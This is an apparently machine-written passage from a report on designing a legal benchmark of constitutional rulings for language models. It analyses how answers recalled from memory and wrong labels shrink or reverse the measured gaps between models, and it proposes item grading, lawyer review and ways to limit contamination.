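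- *r* is the share of items that the model answers by recalling the label.
- *e* is the share of labels that are wrong.

The model gets every recalled item "right", because it repeats the label even when the label is wrong. It can score on the remaining items in two ways. It may reason correctly about an item with a correct label, or reason wrongly about an item with a wrong label. With only two possible answers, those two mistakes match. The expected score *S* is therefore:

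*S* = *r* + (1 − *r*)[*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*]

This assumes that the model is equally accurate on items with right and wrong labels, and that the items it recalls are no easier or harder than the others. Comparing two models also requires assuming that they recall the same share of items.

The table applies the formula to two models, one with an accuracy of 0.80 and one with 0.70. All the numbers are illustrative.

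| | Famous set | Obscure set |
|---|---|---|
| Items answered by recall (*r*) | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Wrong labels (*e*) | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Score of the better model | 0.897 | 0.753 |
| Score of the weaker model | 0.848 | 0.677 |
| Gap between them | 4.9 points | 7.6 points |

The true gap between the models is 10 points. Each set multiplies that gap by (1 − *r*)(1 − 2*e*), which is 0.49 for the famous set and 0.76 for the obscure one. Recalled items can't separate the models because both get them right. A wrong label reduces the measured gap twice as much as a missing item does, because the model that reasons worse is more likely to match it.

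The obscure set shows a larger gap until about 24% of its labels are wrong, when 0.95(1 − 2*e*) falls to 0.49. Comparing gaps alone somewhat overstates its advantage, because scores near 75% vary more by chance than scores near 90%. If chance affected the two models' scores independently, the expected gap would reach the usual 95% significance level with about 350 famous items or 270 obscure ones. The two sets would need the same number of items to reach that level if about 14% of the obscure set's labels were wrong.

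The result also depends heavily on the guess that models answer half of the famous items from memory. If they recalled only 10%, the obscure set would show a larger gap than the famous set only if fewer than 4% of its labels were wrong. With 10% wrong labels, the obscure set shows the larger gap only if models recall more than about 22% of the famous items.

The CaseHOLD results in *Commit or Abstain?* can be used to roughly estimate *r*. If removing the citation prevents recall and changes nothing else, the score should fall by *r*(1 − *a*). Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 88.7% to 83.5%, which implies that it answered about 32% of the items from memory. GPT-6 Luna lost one point, which implies about 4%. These estimates are uncertain because there were only 406 items and the rest of the passage could still have triggered recall. But they show that a model's score may fall only slightly even if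 it recalled many answers, when it would have reached most of the same answers by reasoning.

### How often labels are wrong

Nobody seems to have measured how many labels from obscure constitutional rulings are wrong, so the 10% is also a guess. Audits of other AI tests suggest it is realistic. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong in ten common sets of images, text and sound. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions were faulty, counting unclear questions as well as wrong answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found wrong or physically impossible reference answers in 16 of 99 physics questions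 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set written by experts.

Expert review doesn't reliably remove such faults. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* mentions an estimate that 5–10% were still faulty. OpenAI then audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least 59.4% of them had serious faults, such as automatic checks that rejected working solutions. The audited tasks were unusually hard, so this rate doesn't apply to the rest. But even if every other task were sound, about 16% of the set would be faulty.

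### Where the assumptions fail

Models differ in how much they recall, as their citation-only scores in *Commit or Abstain?* showed. Suppose model X reasons with 80% accuracy and recalls 30% of a famous set, while model Y reasons with 70% accuracy and recalls 60%. If 1% of the labels are wrong, X scores 85.6% and Y scores 87.8%, so the weaker reasoner ranks first on the famous set.

Label errors can also cluster. Gema and colleagues found faults in 57% of the virology questions they checked and in more than 10% of those on professional law, where questions often assumed American law without saying so. Constitutional labels are probably most often wrong where the law is disputed, which is also where a better model has the most room to outperform. For example, a set of 200 obscure items might have three wrong labels among 150 settled items and 17 among 50 disputed ones, for an overall error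 rate of 10%. If two models differ only on the disputed items, a true 10-point gap shows as 3.0 points, compared with 7.6 if the errors were spread evenly. That is smaller than the gap on the famous set.

A careful model may even lose marks for anticipating a reversal, as it would have on the 2023 *Rahimi* item. In an extreme case, ten of 100 labels are wrong because lower courts made a mistake that the Supreme Court later corrects. Models X and Y both answer 70 of the other 90 items correctly. On the ten mislabeled items, X gives the correct answer and Y repeats the courts' mistake. Y then scores 80 and X scores 70, although X answered 80 items correctly and Y only 70.

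Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, found a milder version of this in a test of tax calculations. The program that generated the labels had failed to apply an instruction to enter zero when a subtotal was negative, which made 27 of 300 labels wrong. Correcting them cut Claude Haiku 5.5's lead over Gemma 4 from 14 answers to four. The wrong labels had widened the gap because they penalised Gemma's correct answers more often than Claude's, whereas random errors would have narrowed it.

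Claims that label errors leave model rankings intact may not hold for systematic errors. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) reports that randomly flipping labels in 1,000 simulations barely changed the order of the models, but notes that this doesn't rule out systematic bias. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels left the ranking unchanged, but also that larger image models tended to reproduce the systematic errors. On one dataset, if the share of mislabelled images rose by just 6%, a smaller model would beat a larger one on the corrected labels but still lose to it on the original labels.

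Recall may also affect rankings less than the formula suggests. *BenchMarker* (2026) ranked ten models on 12 multiple-choice tests. Removing items that appeared to be contaminated left the ranking unchanged, while removing badly written ones moved models by up to two places. This is a reason not to accept worse items to avoid contamination. But the ranking would also have stayed the same if the models had recalled similar numbers of answers, even though recall would have narrowed the gaps between their scores.

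A model can also match a wrong label, or pass a faulty task, because it has memorized the expected answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible because their checks required details missing from the instructions. On one of them, the model's reasoning included information from the software's release notes. Gema and colleagues found that models scored at least as well on faulty law questions as on sound ones, which may mean that they had memorized the answers.

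A builder can treat unusually high agreement with wrong labels as a warning sign of memorization. A model with an accuracy of 0.80 should match only 20% of wrong labels without recall, but 60% if it recalls half of them. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) found one model that agreed with wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. They couldn't tell whether the model had seen the test or its developers had tuned it too closely to such tests.

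### Ranking a model and certifying one

A test can contain some errors and still rank two models correctly. Certifying a model for government use requires showing that it rarely fails, so much smaller error rates in the test become a problem.

Suppose a department requires a score of 95% on a set with 10% wrong labels. A model that reasons perfectly and recalls nothing scores 90% and fails. To pass, it would have to recall half of the wrong labels. Lowering the requirement to 90% would not solve the problem. A model that gets one case in 50 wrong scores 88.4%, which is only about three answers below a perfect model on a set of 200, so chance could easily hide the difference.

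*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow et al., 2025) showed how wrong labels can hide real failures. Researchers had stopped using many older tests once models scored 90% to 95%, partly because they blamed the remaining errors on bad labels. Vendrow and colleagues gave questions from 15 such tests to several models and inspected every question that at least one model missed. In a sample of 300 school mathematics problems, they removed 27 and corrected three. On most of the cleaned tests, no model answered every question correctly. Many of the old errors had come from bad labels, but some were real mistakes on simple questions.

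The method misses a wrong label if every model agrees with it, so a certifying set also needs independent legal review. A competent model should be able to score 100% on the set, and a lawyer should read every failure. A smaller set of this kind would be better evidence for approval than a large one with many doubtful labels. This matters in practice because test authors already propose using such scores in safety and regulatory decisions, as *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) notes.

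### Why authority tends to bring fame

Choosing published rulings that a higher court affirmed and later courts often followed helps avoid wrong labels, but it also selects answers that appear more often in a model's training data. An opinion affirming a ruling reports the original result, and each later court that follows the ruling may restate its holding. Models also recall often-cited rulings best, as the Supreme Court results showed.

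Research on academic papers supports the same conclusion. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more citations a paper had, the more accurately a model reproduced its details. Memorization began to replace guessing at around 90 citations, and the model reproduced records almost word for word beyond about 1,200. Those thresholds may be quite different for court rulings.

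Choosing rulings with slightly more authority can still improve the test, even if models recall more of the answers from memory. Suppose choosing affirmed but rarely cited rulings cuts wrong labels from 10% to 3% and raises recall from 5% to 15%. The measured gap between models would then be about 80% of the true gap, up from 76%. Choosing often-followed rulings might cut wrong labels to 1% but raise recall to 40%, which would reduce the measured gap to 59% of the true one.

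Authority that doesn't depend on repetition is better still, such as the support that *Rodriguez* gives the ruling in *Pell*, or the finality that a constitutional court's little-read ruling has in its own country. Lawyers who check a label privately increase confidence in it without adding anything to the internet. They can also judge an obscure case without knowing how it ended, which they can't do with *Miranda*.

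### Comparing the candidates

The four main kinds of candidate differ in recall and authority as follows.

| Candidate | Likely recall | Authority of the label | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little-cited published appeals that apply settled doctrine | Low to moderate | Binding in the circuit, with a higher court's rule behind it | Limited supply and many easy items |
| Unreviewed trial rulings | Probably lowest | Binds no other court | The label depends on one judge |
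| Questions on which courts disagree | Varies with the fame of the dispute | Binding only in some places | Needs a named court and date |
| Final rulings of less-known constitutional courts | Low in many models but possibly high in the best ones | Final at home | Needs local lawyers and tests foreign law |

The little-cited appeals are the best main source for an American test. Trial rulings can add more varied facts, but they are the weakest source unless independent lawyers reach the same answer as the court from binding precedent. Disputed questions are better kept in a separate part of the test.

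A test of the Colombian or Thai constitution should draw mainly on final rulings of that country's constitutional court. Those rulings cannot replace American rulings in a test of the US Constitution, no matter how rarely they appear in models' training data.

### Selecting, grading and rechecking items

A builder could select items in six steps:

1. Set rules for which courts, dates and topics to include before reading any outcomes, then draw rulings at random from those that qualify.
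2. Keep a ruling only if the court decided the constitutional question, and write the facts without the judge's conclusions.
3. Give the item to two constitutional lawyers who don't know the result. Each answers alone and names the precedent that decides the question.
4. Screen the item for recall with each model under test.
5. Record the label with the court, the date of the ruling, the date of the last check and a confidence grade.
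6. Recheck the label on a fixed schedule and whenever a higher court rules on the same subject.

The third step needs to be truly independent. In the Colombian benchmark by Manrique and colleagues, the committee that approved each question consisted of the legal assistant and the specialist who had already reviewed it.

Three grades would be enough for most tests. Grade A is for a binding ruling that applies a settled rule, or a final ruling by an independent constitutional court, when both lawyers agree with it. Grade B is for a ruling that binds no other court, when both lawyers reach the same answer from binding precedent. Grade C is for everything else, including items the lawyers disagree on, and doesn't count toward the main score.

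The record for *Pell* might read: "Violation of the Fourth Amendment; state trial court, 2019; follows *Rodriguez*; last checked 1 December 2026; grade B."

*HLE-Verified* (2026) uses a similar system for Humanity's Last Exam, marking each question as verified, revised or uncertain. It keeps 689 uncertain questions, with notes on why each is in doubt and what expertise could settle it. Grade C items should be kept and annotated in the same way, because a later ruling may settle some of them.

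Grading is a matter of judgment, so another lawyer should recheck a random sample of items from each grade. Each sample has to be fairly large, because three wrong labels in a sample of 100 would still leave a plausible true error rate of anywhere from under 1% to about 8.5%.

Models can help the lawyers decide which labels to recheck first. Land and Bikel looked for items on which stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to disagree with the label. Of the 200 items their method ranked most suspicious, 95% had wrong labels, although another AI model made most of those judgments. Lawyers should still make the final decision on each label, because models often make the same mistakes as each other.

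The builder should also save every model's answers. Xiao and Cai distinguish corrections that allow researchers to rescore old answers from changes that require new ones. After the Supreme Court decided *Rahimi*, a builder could have changed the label and rescored the saved answers. If the item had left out a finding that the man was dangerous, adding it would have changed the question, and every model would have had to answer again. When a builder drops items, the report should give the number before and after, so that readers can see whether a score rose because the set shrank.

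### Reporting scores by grade

The next table returns to models X and Y, which reason with 80% and 70% accuracy. It uses invented rates of recall and label error to show what separate scores can reveal.

| Items | Wrong labels | Recall, X | Recall, Y | Score, X | Score, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous rulings | 1% | 30% | 60% | 85.6% | 87.8% |
| Grade A | 2% | 5% | 20% | 79.9% | 75.4% |
| Grade B | 6% | 2% | 5% | 76.9% | 69.2% |

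Y leads on the famous rulings but falls behind X as recall becomes rarer. If the three groups were the same size, their average would put X ahead by 3.3 points and hide this pattern. Readers who care most about authority can look at grade A, and those more worried about memorization can give more weight to grade B.

A real test shows only the scores, so the builder has to work out why they differ. If Y drops much more than X, recall is a likely cause, though Y may also be worse at unfamiliar facts. If both drop by about the same amount, the labels may be worse or the cases harder. *Multi-Legal-Bench* found that models were 12.7 points less accurate on appeal decisions than on first-instance decisions when identifying the subject of Dutch cases, but 5.9 points more accurate on appeal decisions when classifying Lithuanian cases by type. Comparing grades therefore works best when each grade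 contains similar questions and the same share of violations.

### What happens after publication

Publishing the items makes them much less obscure. The ruling in *Pell* may appear online once, inside a long opinion, but a published item puts the facts, the question and the answer together in a few lines. Al-Lawati and colleagues warn that new tests are hard to keep out of training data because people quickly copy them into other datasets and discussion forums. If later models recalled more than about 39% of the labels in the first example's obscure set, that set would separate models less well than the famous set, and a tenth of its labels would still be wrong.

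OpenAI recommends protecting test items with passwords and adding marker text that helps developers filter them out of training data. It has also called for more privately written tests. These measures help only if developers respect them and nobody posts an unprotected copy. A test built from public rulings can't be fully private, because the original opinions remain available.

Keeping the items secret makes it harder for outsiders to check the results, as Al-Lawati and colleagues point out. This is a serious problem for a constitutional test, because lawyers must be able to challenge its labels. Replacing the items regularly makes scores harder to compare over time. Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing each question only as the internal numbers that a model computes while reading it, which would let models answer the question but not train on its text. They don't test whether this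 works across different models, and lawyers couldn't read the questions in that form.

A practical compromise is to publish the full selection rules and a small sample of items, and let an independent group of lawyers inspect the other items in confidence. Each year the builder could retire a third of the items and publish them with their labels, grades and the lawyers' reasons. Outside lawyers could then check the retired labels without seeing the items still in use, and the remaining two-thirds would allow comparisons with the previous year.
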